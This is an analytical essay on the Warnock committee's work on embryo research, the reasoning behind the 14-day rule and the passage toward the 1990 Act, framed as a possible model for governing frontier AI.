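# Bioethics Commissions as a Model for Governing Frontier AI

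## The problem and the kinds of institution compared

A bioethics commission is a publicly mandated body that deliberates on what the law should allow in medicine and the life sciences. Governments have appointed such bodies since the 1970s, largely filling them with non-scientists such as lawyers, philosophers and clergy. The best known is the committee of inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that the British government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report prepared the way for a statute and a regulator that still govern British fertility clinics and embryo laboratories. Companies and governments have since created ethics bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), several of which disappeared within weeks or years. In parliamentary debates in January 2026, British peers asked for a Warnock-style commission on superintelligence, meaning AI that would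 outperform all human beings (Hansard, 2026).

### What experts can settle

Technical judgment is expert assessment of what is possible, how it works and how risky it is. An embryologist can say how an embryo develops in its first week and how often a transfer to the womb leads to a birth. Whether anyone should be allowed to experiment on that embryo is a moral question, and Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, held that on such questions "there is no such thing as a moral expert".

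Her committee came to this view partly because it found that factual questions could not resolve the issue. Many witnesses and some members began by asking when life begins. They argued that the embryo is alive from conception, so it must be wrong to do anything with it except implant it. Warnock accepted that the embryo was alive but denied that this settled how to treat it, since eggs and sperm are alive and human too. Asking whether the embryo is a person did not resolve the issue either. There are criteria for telling a yellow wagtail from a grey one, but no comparable criteria for persons, because to call something a person is already to take a view on how law or morality should treat it. The committee still had to decide how society ought to treat a human embryo, which no laboratory finding could determine.

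Science can't settle a moral question even when someone adds a simple moral rule, because people can reject the rule without making any scientific mistake. Robert Edwards, a pioneer of fertility treatment, reasoned roughly that right and wrong depend on the balance of pleasure over pain, that early embryos feel no pain, and that research on them is therefore right because it relieves a good deal of suffering. Nobody disputed the biology, but the rule about pleasure and pain comes from utilitarianism, a moral theory. Warnock noticed that the rule would also allow a scientist to keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought no one would tolerate.

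If scientists have no special standing on the moral question, ethicists might. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells proposed in 1984 that governments should staff such committees with people who reason well, know the main ethical theories and can learn the relevant facts. Warnock replied that people with this training would still disagree. That is surely true, but scientists also disagree, and we do not conclude that they lack expertise. Her stronger reply was that the title of expert matters only if everyone else is supposed to accept the expert's conclusion without question, and that nobody will do so on birth, death and the family. This holds even if moral experts exist, because it concerns what people will accept.

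On this view, a commission needs moral authority, meaning that the public, legislators and practitioners accept that it is entitled to say what the law should permit. This is separate from whether the commission is right, and it doesn't require everyone to agree with its conclusions. In the foreword to the 1984 report, which a minister read to the Lords (Hansard, 1984), the committee conceded that some people would think it had put its barriers in the wrong places, and claimed only to have stated its conclusions clearly and laid open its reasoning. Warnock hoped for rules to which, whatever their reservations, "everyone would be prepared to consent". She thought the law needed this consent because a population can hold contradictory moral opinions indefinitely, but a statute has to be definite and bind even people who reject its ethical basis.

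According to Warnock, many scientists wanted to give up part of the burden of judging what was morally acceptable, and to work without the threat of private prosecutions or disruption by opponents. Doctors on her committee were at first reluctant to voice moral opinions and preferred to speak of professional ethics.

### The technologies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment for infertility in which sperm fertilises an egg in a laboratory dish instead of in the body. A doctor collects eggs from the ovaries, usually after hormones have made several ripen at once. An embryologist adds sperm, or injects a single sperm into each egg, and keeps the resulting embryos for some days in culture, a nutrient fluid. The doctor then places an embryo in the womb, and the clinic can freeze the others for later attempts, so patients may finish treatment with embryos they no longer need. The first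 IVF baby was born in 1978. Lyne (2025), in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, reported an estimate of 13 to 17 million births worldwide by 2024. In Britain, preliminary figures from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), put IVF births at about 21,400 in 2024, or one in every 31 births (*Fertility treatment 2024*, 2026). About 30% of embryos transferred that year led to a birth, and only 8% did for patients aged 43 or 44.

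Embryo research uses embryos that no one will implant. During the first week a fertilised egg divides into a cluster of cells and then a hollow ball. The ball's outer layer forms much of the placenta, and some of its inner cells form the body. Around day six or seven an embryo in the womb starts to burrow into the lining, where researchers can hardly observe it, which is one reason they want to study embryos in a dish. At about two weeks the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body plan. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) says the purposes of the research include better infertility treatment, tests for genetic and chromosomal abnormalities, and knowledge of how embryos develop. Most of the embryos are donated by IVF patients. British law also lets researchers create embryos from donated eggs and sperm if they can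 show an exceptional need, but the council's review found only three published British studies that used such embryos, compared with 121 that used donated ones. Researchers need a licence, may not keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days, and must destroy it when the licensed work ends. People who think even the earliest embryo deserves the same protection as a child object to destroying it, however useful the results.

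The House of Lords Library broadly defines AI as the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains that a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task in many settings, such as producing text, images or audio. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models using a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a large network until the network's output fits an enormous body of examples. Further training then rewards useful answers and completed tasks. Engineers choose the examples and rewards but do not write the resulting abilities line by line, so they find out much of what a model can do only by testing it. Many of these models also act as agents, using software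 and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

In AI, too, some institutions supply only technical judgment. The nations at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, complained that the institute's work was scientific and dealt with what models currently do, not what they should do. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied later that month, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that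 the institute also works with others on the implications for society and the economy.

### Four kinds of body

A government that wants moral advice on a new technique can appoint a one-off inquiry. Ministers choose the members and set the terms of reference, and the inquiry disbands once it has reported. The terms can be narrow. The terms for Warnock's committee excluded abortion, and the committee left the subject alone even where its proposals seemed to conflict with the abortion law. An inquiry can only persuade ("we did not dictate, we advised", in Warnock's words), but the prospect of legislation still limits what it recommends. Warnock saw no point in recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or that no one could enforce, and she reported that some members found this hard to accept.

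A standing national council does similar work but has no end date. It can take up new subjects as they arise and return to old ones when the science or public opinion has changed. France and Germany have such councils, and in Britain the Nuffield Council on Bioethics serves as one. Being permanent does not give a council the power to change the law. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended that researchers be allowed to study embryos for up to 30 days, but the existing limit stayed in force because only Parliament could change it.

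A licensing body is an authority whose permission is legally required for a named activity. The HFEA licenses, monitors and inspects every British fertility clinic and every centre that does research on human embryos, and it can take enforcement action against them. It works at arm's length from the health department and is funded by licence fees, treatment fees and a small government grant. Much of its work is deciding particular cases, such as whether a clinic meets the standard or whether a project serves one of the purposes listed in the statute. It can license only what the statute allows, and it may refuse even that. Somebody else has to set the general moral limits, and in Britain Warnock's committee of inquiry did much of this beforehand. The committee also proposed the licensing body itself, which the government's summary of July 1984 described as independent, statutory and with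 "substantial lay representation" (Hansard, 1984).

The company board is the most common form in AI. A firm's directors or executives create it, choose its members and pay for its work. Most of these boards can only give advice, although a few AI companies have given theirs legal powers over the company. Most also consider only one firm's products, so a rival can still sell what the board has advised against.

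### Five questions for every case

The label on a body says little about how it works. A national council may have less influence than a single inquiry, and a company board may have more formal power than a council. Five questions make the cases comparable:

- Who created the body, and who could end it?
- Who sat on it?
- How did it obtain its technical facts?
- What could it compel?
- What changed because of it?

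Whoever creates an institution often has the power to abolish it, but the effort required varies widely. Legislators must publicly repeal or amend a statute to abolish a statutory regulator, whereas a chief executive can close an advisory board with an announcement.

A lay member is someone who does not work in the field under judgment, whatever their other expertise. A judge or a professor of philosophy is a lay member of an embryology committee, and an embryologist would be a lay member of a committee on AI. Lay members may still have a stake in the research. When Warnock's committee proposed lay people for the licensing body, it added a separate condition that they should have no financial interest in the research. There is also no neutral way to choose members. Warnock admitted she had no satisfactory answer when people asked why the government had chosen those individuals, or her as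 chairman. But she thought that a committee without internal divisions would have been unrepresentative, and that ministers who hoped for a single clear voice were rightly disappointed.

Lay members depend on others for technical facts. In BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, Warnock recalled that the non-medical majority of the committee, herself included, started out "astonishingly ignorant" of how an embryo develops. A body with lay members can learn from its own experts, outside witnesses, or inspectors and mandatory reports, and these sources differ in how much control the people being judged have over the information. British clinics must by law send the HFEA data on the treatments they carry out. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords in January 2026 that the AI Security Institute tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies that made them.

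Institutions differ in how much they can compel. The weakest can only give advice, which a government or company may ignore without explanation. An institution has somewhat more power if the recipient is legally required to accept its recommendations or publish reasons for refusing them. A licensing body can stop an activity by withholding permission. Criminal law is stronger still, and a commission may help shape it but does not enforce it.

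The last question is the hardest to answer because it is about constraint, meaning a change in what researchers or companies do, or may lawfully do, that would not otherwise have happened. A fall in some activity is not enough to show constraint. The number of embryos that British patients donated to research peaked at around 17,000 in 2004 and had dropped to 675 by 2019, according to figures that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites. One suggested explanation is the legal rule that donors must consent to a specific, named project, which would count as constraint. Another is that scientists had moved on to stem cells, which might well have happened without a regulator. The council did not say how much of the fall each explained. A prohibition may also have no effect for years, until scientists become able to do what it forbids, as happened with the limit on embryo culture.

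## The Warnock inquiry, 1982–1984

### The committee and its chairman

No British statute dealt with IVF in July 1978, when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham. Lord Glenarthur, a junior health minister, told the Lords in 1984 that the birth had caused wonder but also disquiet about where the technology might lead (Hansard). He said people had come to believe that the issues were wider than medical ethics and that society as a whole should examine them. Peers had pressed for an inquiry in July 1982, and one thought IVF could "imperil the dignity of the human race". *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) places these calls within a conservative reaction against the reforms of the 1960s. Some campaigners hoped that a law on IVF would let them try to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967.

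The government appointed the committee later that year. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) reproduces its terms of reference. Ministers asked it to consider "recent and potential developments" in human fertilisation and embryology, along with their social, ethical and legal implications, and to recommend policies and safeguards. The word "potential" let members propose rules for things that no scientist could yet do. The inquiry also covered much more than embryo research, including surrogacy, the donation and freezing of eggs and sperm, sex selection and cloning.

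The committee had sixteen members, including Warnock. Six were doctors, among them obstetricians, general practitioners, a neurologist and a psychiatrist. One was a research biologist, Anne McLaren, whom the government chose after the geneticist Walter Bodmer could not serve. The other nine, a majority, came from outside medicine and biology and included lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

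Warnock was a moral philosopher who had taught at Oxford and written books on ethics. She had also been headmistress of a girls' school, and in the 1970s she had chaired a government inquiry into special education that changed how British schools taught disabled children. A philosopher suited ministers' aims for the committee, which Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, describes as maintaining public trust and providing outside oversight of science. An embryologist or fertility doctor in the chair would have been judging close colleagues.

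### How it took evidence

The committee met eighteen times between October 1982 and June 1984. A small secretariat of civil servants under Jenny Croft wrote papers for each meeting, setting out the facts and the questions that members had to decide. Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in human reproduction sent in evidence, and 21 of them also gave it orally. The public sent 695 letters and submissions. The members regretted that they had not heard from a wider range of minority and special interest groups.

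Hammond-Browning read the 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations and counted 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 that were inconclusive or gave no clear opinion. Letters were far more one-sided. By November 1983, according to a tally Franklin found in the health department's files, eight correspondents had written in support of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos.

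The committee would have recommended a ban if it had simply counted letters. Its decision not to is defensible, because people who object to something are much more likely to write to the government about it. But the committee never published the submissions, and its report did not explain how much weight it gave any of them, so outsiders reading the report in 1984 could not check how the submissions had affected the committee's reasoning.

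### Rival views of the embryo

Some witnesses held that the embryo is a person from fertilisation. The Catholic bishops of Great Britain wrote that each new life is the life "not of a potential human being but of a ...". Secular bodies took similar positions. The law faculty at Southampton University called fertilisation the starting point of meaningful life and wanted Parliament to ban experiments. The Association of Liberal Lawyers wanted the law to treat the embryo as a human life from conception, with any exceptions spelled out.

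Others thought the embryo was not yet a person but mattered because it could become one. They disagreed about whether this ruled out research. The Welsh National School of Medicine concluded that nobody should do research on whole embryos. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis agreed that the embryo was a potential person but held that its value rises gradually from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth. The Council would therefore allow research if its purpose was to prevent suffering, it had a good prospect of eventually saving lives, it stopped at a very early stage, and the researchers treated the embryo with respect.

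The Royal College of General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent. Hammond-Browning replies that a newborn cannot consent either, yet the law allows some research on young children. I think she is right that lack of consent is not enough by itself to rule out embryo research. The objection has force only if an embryo is the kind of being whose consent we ought to seek, which is the point in dispute.

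Supporters of research mostly pointed to its potential benefits. Birmingham University expected research to help patients who had miscarried, and doctors at Leeds hoped for treatments for infertility and ways to prevent inherited disease. Supporters wrote much less about the embryo's moral status than opponents did. Some people held the most permissive view, that the early embryo was a collection of cells that needed no protection.

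The majority of the committee ended up close to the rabbis' gradualist view, although Hammond-Browning found no other submission that put it so clearly. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes gradualism as plausible and in line with most people's intuitions. However, the committee needed a cutoff date, and gradualism does not supply one because it holds that the embryo's value rises smoothly.

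### From embryology to fourteen days

In October 1983 the secretariat circulated a paper listing the questions about embryo research. Members had already set aside the question of when life begins. The paper offered three possible cut-off points: five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when it finishes implanting; and fourteen days. It also warned that many of the limits suggested by supporters of research simply reflected how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, and that a technical breakthrough would remove the justification for such a limit.

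Members therefore wanted to find a difference in the embryo itself, and they relied on McLaren for this. She gave them a paper on the stages at which one might draw a line. No copy survives, but she published an article, *Where to Draw the Line?*, in 1984. Franklin thinks it highly probable that the secretariat drew on the lost paper for the two-page account of development it prepared for the November meeting.

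According to that account, each cell of the very early embryo can still become a complete embryo. By the hollow-ball stage most cells have lost this capacity, and only a small group inside the ball, which flattens into a disc, gives rise to the fetus. The secretariat called this group "the embryo proper". Until then, "embryo" had covered everything that grew from the fertilised egg. The new term let members say that what they most wanted to protect had not yet formed in the first days.

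The primitive streak appears on the disc at about two weeks. Croft recalled in 2008 that a disc may form one streak, two or none, so that until then nobody can tell whether the embryo will become one individual, twins or nothing. She thought this was what persuaded most members. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The strongest protection is owed to an individual human being.
2. Before the streak appears, it is not settled how many individuals, if any, will develop.
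3. So before the streak appears there is no definite individual to whom that protection is owed.

McLaren said, in a remark Cavaliere quotes, that if she had to choose a stage and say "This is when I began being me", it would be this one. The committee also considered the capacity to feel pain, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes, and an embryo has no nervous system at fourteen days.

The philosopher John Harris, who supported embryo research, thought the streak was irrelevant. He argued that if potential is what matters, the embryo has it before the streak appears as much as afterwards, and the streak only shows how many potential people there are. This is a good objection to anyone who bases the embryo's claim on its potential. The twinning argument is stronger against the view that one particular person exists from fertilisation, though an opponent can still answer that an amoeba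 is a single organism before it divides.

The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research. Croft had expected serious trouble but reported afterwards that it was the most constructive meeting so far. Members agreed on the line of reasoning that day but not on the limit. On 8 December some of them proposed fourteen days, which they believed scientists widely regarded as reasonable, and the committee agreed. The minutes give the limit as the completion of implantation or fourteen days after fertilisation, with a reference to the primitive streak to be added.

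The Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association had recently recommended a fourteen-day limit in guidelines, and an American advisory board had proposed it in 1979, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out. Two Scottish medical bodies proposed 21 days, and the Home Office's chief inspector proposed 20. The committee therefore took a figure already in circulation, rather than working one out from embryology alone, and found a reason for it that did not depend on what laboratories could do.

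### Why a number of days

Warnock thought the rule would fail if it relied on the biological event the committee had found instead of a number of days. "It was no good having a developmental point", she said in the 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, because another scientist would call a different point more important, or somebody might say that a particular embryo was developing late. Anyone could count days on a calendar and know when the embryo had to be destroyed.

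The committee wanted to make it a crime to exceed the 14-day limit, which made clarity more important, because a researcher who might be prosecuted needs to know in advance what is forbidden. An inspector can also check a dated laboratory record without judging the state of an embryo. Cook's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". The 14-day rule is therefore a bright-line rule, meaning a limit stated so that anyone can tell whether someone has crossed it.

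She admitted that the figure was arbitrary in one sense. The committee had not chosen it at random, but "it might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". Croft said more bluntly that there was no point at which the embryo became special, and that justifying fourteen days was "a bit tortuous".

The Nuffield Council says that embryos could be kept alive for five or six days at most when the committee set its limit, and Cavaliere puts the longest anyone managed before 2016 at about seven. By 1971, Robert Edwards and his colleagues had already grown human embryos to the hollow-ball stage, which takes about five days. Peers understated the maximum in 2026 when they said it had been only about two days. Their figure may have come from fertility treatment, since doctors at the time of the inquiry usually transferred embryos to the womb at around that age. Even by the higher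 figures, the limit was about twice what any laboratory could reach, and in 1984 it did not stop any experiment that scientists were able to perform.

### Recommendations and dissents

The committee made 64 recommendations. The most important was for a statutory authority to license and inspect infertility services and embryo research, and to advise the government on new developments. The authority's chairman, like many of its members, was to be a lay person.

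On research, the committee proposed that the law should give the embryo some protection, but not absolute protection. Anyone using a human embryo in the laboratory without a licence would commit a crime. Nobody could keep one alive beyond fourteen days, or place an embryo in a woman's womb after using it for research. Transferring a human embryo to the womb of another species would also be a crime. Within these limits, scientists could use embryos left over from treatment and create embryos for research.

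The committee also recommended that the law treat children conceived with donated sperm as legitimate, which it did not do at the time. It wanted to ban surrogacy services, whether an agency or an individual doctor provided them.

Members who disagreed published three formal dissents:

- **Surrogacy:** two members, Wendy Greengross and David Davies, did not want to close the door on surrogacy completely and would have let the new authority license some agencies.
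- **All embryo research:** three members held that it was wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it.
- **Creating embryos for research:** four members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed making embryos for the purpose.

Only nine of the sixteen members supported the recommendation to allow the creation of embryos for research, and the other seven rejected it. Research on leftover embryos had a much larger majority, thirteen to three. All sixteen agreed that the embryo should have some legal protection.

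### Law and shared moral feeling

Warnock eventually proposed a criminal offence for conduct that she did not personally think wrong. In October 1983 Croft recorded that Warnock had told the secretariat in confidence that she could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. But Warnock recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off point.

Warnock explained the committee's position in a 1986 lecture that Hammond-Browning quotes. Its task was to advise ministers on legislation, "not to utter and publish morally profound propositions." Members had tried to relate possible laws to their own moral beliefs and to those that witnesses described, but these beliefs were not consistent with each other. Even members who reached the same conclusion often had different reasons for it. She hoped to find a policy that would be "if not right then at least all right"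 to the largest number of people.

If the law must reflect shared moral feeling, it is hard to see what it could reflect when people do not share a view of the embryo. Warnock's answer was that people disagreed about where the limit should be but agreed that there had to be one. The foreword to the report describes a general wish for "some principles or other" to govern the new techniques, and states that "there must be some barriers that are not to be crossed". The committee thought that a society without any such limits on how it treated human life would have no moral scruples. On this view, having a limit matters more than its exact position, provided that it falls within a range most people can tolerate and that everyone can tell where it is.

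A weakness of the theory is that a person can agree that there must be a limit without consenting to fourteen days, as someone who would set it at fertilisation does. In response to the report, the Royal College of General Practitioners, which had called experiments on embryos unethical, said that its members could not agree and looked to the proposed licensing authority to deal with the ethical issues. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland moved the other way, from being willing to accept research that benefited the particular embryo to opposing all embryo research.

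Cavaliere describes the committee's approach as a form of moral relativism, the view that no moral judgment is true for everyone, but Warnock's position does not require that view. A person can believe that a moral question has a correct answer, and even that they know it, while doubting that the criminal law should impose it on a deeply divided population.

### Objections and replies

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had held Oxford's chair of moral philosophy, objected that the committee had relied on sentiment where it should have given arguments. In his view, a widely shared feeling may be just a prejudice, and we can find out only by asking what reasons support it. Harris similarly argued that not every feeling is a moral feeling, and that moral feelings should be judged by whether they help to save lives and make the world better.

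Warnock followed David Hume in thinking that morality depends on feeling as well as reason, and she did not accept that calculation alone could settle moral questions. The report's foreword states that such questions involve "strong sentiments" about the nature of an activity as well as its consequences. A utilitarian must also decide whether the embryo's interests count before adding up benefits and harms, and the calculation cannot settle that. Her reply is a convincing account of what legislators need, because a law that offends most people's feelings is unlikely to last. But it is less convincing as an answer to Hare, who could accept all this and still ask whether the feelings were justified.

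Harris also accused the committee of evasion because it declined to say when the embryo becomes a person and asked instead how people ought to treat it. He thought these were largely the same question. Hammond-Browning defends the committee by arguing that no group with such varied members could have agreed on an answer, and that any answer would have had implications for abortion. Granting the embryo full moral status from fertilisation would have undermined the Abortion Act, while granting it none before birth would have removed the reason for a time limit on abortions. This explains why it was prudent to avoid the question, though doing so may still have been evasive.

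The fourteen-day limit did not address the objection of those who believed that any destructive research wrongs the embryo. The anti-abortion group LIFE called the committee's treatment of its case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty" and the dissenting members' objections "woefully weak-kneed". Warnock accepted that people were entitled to believe an embryo's life is sacred from the start, and she did not claim to have refuted them, but she thought this belief could not by itself determine the law for people who did not share it. But her opponents regarded the embryo as a third party in need of protection, and someone who thinks that an act kills an innocent person will not be satisfied to hear that other people disagree.

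Critics still suspected that the committee had drawn its line to suit scientists, and several facts support the suspicion. The medical profession had already proposed the same figure, a working biologist had supplied the embryology, and the limit was well beyond what any laboratory could then reach. The Association of Liberal Lawyers had warned in 1983 that dating human life from implantation seemed "expressly designed" to permit unrestricted experiments. Critics later said much the same of "pre-embryo", the term supporters of research used for the embryo before the primitive streak appears.

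Other evidence counts against the charge. If the committee had wanted only to please researchers, it could have left the limit to professional guidelines or set none at all, as the British Humanist Association recommended. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists did not want fourteen days written into law, and other supporters of research complained that the limit was too rigid. They could see that a fixed number would restrict research once culture methods improved, as it did some thirty years later. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the HFEA, describes the arrangement in *The Embryo and the Regulator* as a bargain that let scientists do their work so long as it was tightly regulated. Warnock never thought the regulation too tight, and late in her life she said in Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule* that if there was over-regulation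 it was "a fault on the right side".

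## From the report to the 1990 Act

### A hostile reception

Parliament debated the Warnock report in 1984, a few months after it was published. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) found from the official record that most of the peers who spoke on 31 October and most of the MPs who spoke on 23 November firmly opposed embryo research. Lord Rawlinson called the report "defective" because it had not dealt with the basic moral principle. The Earl of Halsbury described embryo research as "murder in a moral sense". Warnock's committee had declined to say when an embryo becomes a person, so it had no answer for peers who thought the morality of the research depended entirely on that question.

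Ministers accepted in both Houses that legislation was urgent and promised it soon, according to the sociologist Michael Mulkay (2009), in *Political parties and ministerial tactics*. They acted quickly on surrogacy, and a 1985 Act banned commercial agencies. But they did not introduce a bill on embryo research until the 1989–90 parliamentary session.

### Powell's bill

On 5 December 1984 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative health minister who now sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It was a private member's bill, which is brought by an individual MP and gets very little debating time unless the government provides more. Powell wanted to make it a crime to create, keep or use an IVF embryo except to help a named woman have a child. Two doctors would apply on her behalf, and the minister would have to approve the application. The bill would allow fertility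 treatment to continue but end research that destroyed embryos.

Powell's reasoning was closer to Warnock's than his conclusion suggests. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), he thought nobody could say when a human being begins, and he said he would make the same plea to "an assembly of atheists in an atheist country". He appealed to the revulsion he had felt on reading the report, which he believed most people shared. Warnock had wanted the law to respect moral feeling, and Powell's supporters offered evidence of it in a petition with 2 million signatures, collected in under two months. Powell also objected to Parliament handing its judgment to a licensing body that would decide case by case whether to allow something "inherently repugnant".

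On 15 February 1985 MPs approved the bill in principle at its second reading, by 238 votes to 66. The two senior health ministers, Norman Fowler and Kenneth Clarke, voted against it, but three other ministers in their department voted for it. According to The Spectator's *Notes* (1985), the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a comprehensive law based on the Warnock report. But most of the Cabinet had abstained, and The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) judged the government too divided to give Powell the extra time he needed.

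The bill got through its committee stage in March but ran out of time on 3 May, when the whole House was considering amendments. Andrew Bowden, a Conservative MP who backed the bill, then won first place in a random ballot that let him propose a motion on 7 June. He proposed that the House sit that day for as long as it took to finish the bill.

Opponents used up most of the time available for Bowden's motion. Dennis Skinner, a Labour MP, moved the formal motion to hold a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, which took precedence. He began at 9.36 in the morning, and the by-election debate ran to more than 25,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). Petitions followed, and Bowden did not get to speak until 2.15. Michael Foot, the former Labour leader, was arguing against him when time ran out at 2.30, so MPs never voted on Bowden's motion. Three decades later, in Hansard's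 *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2016), Skinner said that whenever he heard of stem cell research saving lives, he recalled the filibuster and thought it "was not a bad thing at all".

Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative, tried again with much the same bill in 1986, and opponents again prevented a vote. He complained, as Hansard records, that a huge majority was losing to "the tactics of the minority". The year before, Foot had argued that the government should legislate on such a subject after consulting the medical authorities, and that a private member should not push a bill through by suspending the normal timetable. That was a reasonable view of how to make law, but also a convenient one for someone who was losing the vote. Warnock's compromise had survived because its defenders knew the rules of the House, though they had not yet persuaded a majority of those voting.

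### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

While Parliament argued, the medical profession set up its own version of the regulator that Warnock had recommended. Leaders of the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists agreed on the idea two weeks after the hostile Lords debate. They formed the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. Its chairman, according to Hansard (1985), was Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, and lay members sat with doctors and scientists. The authority was small and cost £82,000 in its first year, which the two founding bodies agreed to share.

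The authority licensed both fertility clinics and research on human eggs, sperm and embryos. Centres submitted proposals, and members normally visited them before deciding, according to AIM25's archive catalogue, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Researchers had to explain why animal studies could not supply the same information and show that the work was relevant to a clinical problem such as infertility or genetic disease, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*.

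It is hard to tell how much research this prevented, because the college's archivists later agreed to have the unsuccessful applications destroyed. After the authority's first report, an editorial in The Spectator (1986) complained that the public was hearing that everything was under control, while experimenters were hearing that anything was allowed unless it would cause a scandal. The authority had made itself easier to criticize by saying in the report that it did not want to write "restrictive and rigid guidelines".

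The authority also had no power over anyone who ignored it. In 1990 Clarke, by then health secretary, told MPs that researchers could legally do whatever they liked with human embryos, including trying to clone people or create human-animal hybrids. He said they refrained out of a sense of responsibility and because they voluntarily followed the authority's guidelines. But Jo Richardson, a Labour MP who had opposed Powell's bill, had said in a debate recorded in Hansard (1988) that the authority's performance showed the profession could not control some of its own members in IVF.

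Richardson took this as a reason to put licensing into law. In the government's consultation, 70% of respondents wanted a statutory body, including the authority itself, which later changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority. By 1990 MPs had seen a licensing system operate for five years, and doctors had accepted it and even wanted to strengthen it, so it was hard to argue that Warnock's proposal was unworkable.

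### Scientists, patients and genetic disease

Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, at Cambridge, had just begun a five-year programme of embryo research when Parliament turned against it. From November 1984 they wrote to MPs and newspapers, and in January they organised a meeting in the Commons. They joined forces with the Birth Control Campaign, a lobbying group that already had political contacts. The MRC at first preferred to keep a low profile, but after the February vote it assigned a staff member to help them. Johnson co-wrote the 2011 history of these events, so it is partly a participant's account, though it draws on extensive archives.

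In November 1985 the campaigners founded Progress, a group that won the support of disability charities such as MENCAP. Patients also joined the campaign, and Clarke recalled that MPs had received pleas from infertile people for years. But infertility did not become the campaign's main theme.

That was preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an IVF embryo for a genetic disease, usually by removing a cell, and transfer only unaffected embryos to the womb. Anne McLaren, the Warnock committee's embryologist, drafted the report's two paragraphs on the idea and thought it unlikely to be feasible for a considerable time. In March 1985, a month after Powell's victory, she co-wrote an article in *Nature* that described the means as "almost to hand". Scientists had not yet published the DNA-copying method later used for the first PGD pregnancies. Theodosiou and Johnson conclude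 that the threat of a ban, more than any technical advance, made scientists pursue PGD seriously.

Embryo testing also divided the opponents of research. Powell approved of it and told the committee examining his bill that the bill would allow it. David Poole, who chaired an association of anti-abortion lawyers, then withdrew his support because doctors would be able to discard embryos with genetic defects. Roy Cunningham, a health department official, warned Powell that developing the test would require further research, which the bill might forbid. Campaigners for research could now argue that anyone who wanted the test had to permit the research. This argument appealed particularly to MPs who disliked late abortions, since the test offered some couples a way to avoid them.

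In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. The question assumed this benefit, which opponents disputed, but the result showed campaigners what to emphasise. The briefing that Progress sent to every MP in January 1988 gave five lines to IVF treatment and 28 to "preventing handicap".

Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the promised benefit, the first pregnancy after PGD. They had identified the sex of embryos so that couples at risk of passing on a disease that affects boys could have girls.

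### The word "pre-embryo"

The authority's first report adopted the word "pre-embryo" for the stages before the primitive streak. The American biologist Clifford Grobstein had used it in 1979, but Warnock's committee had called every stage from fertilisation an embryo. McLaren regretted this, and explained in a 1986 letter to *Nature* that she had missed the meeting where members chose that term, and that embryologists had traditionally reserved "embryo" for what forms at the primitive streak. *The Spectator* called the new word "thoroughly dishonest" insofar as it was meant to disguise the continuity of human development.

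McLaren meant to distinguish "the embryo proper" from the cells around it. But a name that implies the embryo does not yet exist makes the moral question look easier than it is. *Fertile ground for debate*, a Times Higher Education review of Mulkay's book on the debates, lists the scientists' authority to name what was in the dish among their rhetorical advantages.

The word "pre-embryo" probably mattered less than its critics feared. Clarke spoke of "the early embryo" when he opened the 1990 debate, and the Act also uses "embryo" for the stages before the primitive streak. The word's use on consent forms was more troubling. Lord Kennet pointed out that the Interim Licensing Authority wanted clinics to put "pre-embryo" on the forms patients completed before researchers could use their embryos, although the health department and the MRC avoided the term (Hansard, 1990). The minister replied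 that the wording was up to the authority.

### Two clauses and a free vote

In November 1987 the government published a White Paper, a statement of the law it intended to propose. It offered Parliament two clauses on research, one banning it and the other permitting it under licence. Members would choose between them in a free vote, without instructions from their parties. Tony Newton, the health minister, told MPs that his office gave him "no special status to advise on matters of conscience or morality".

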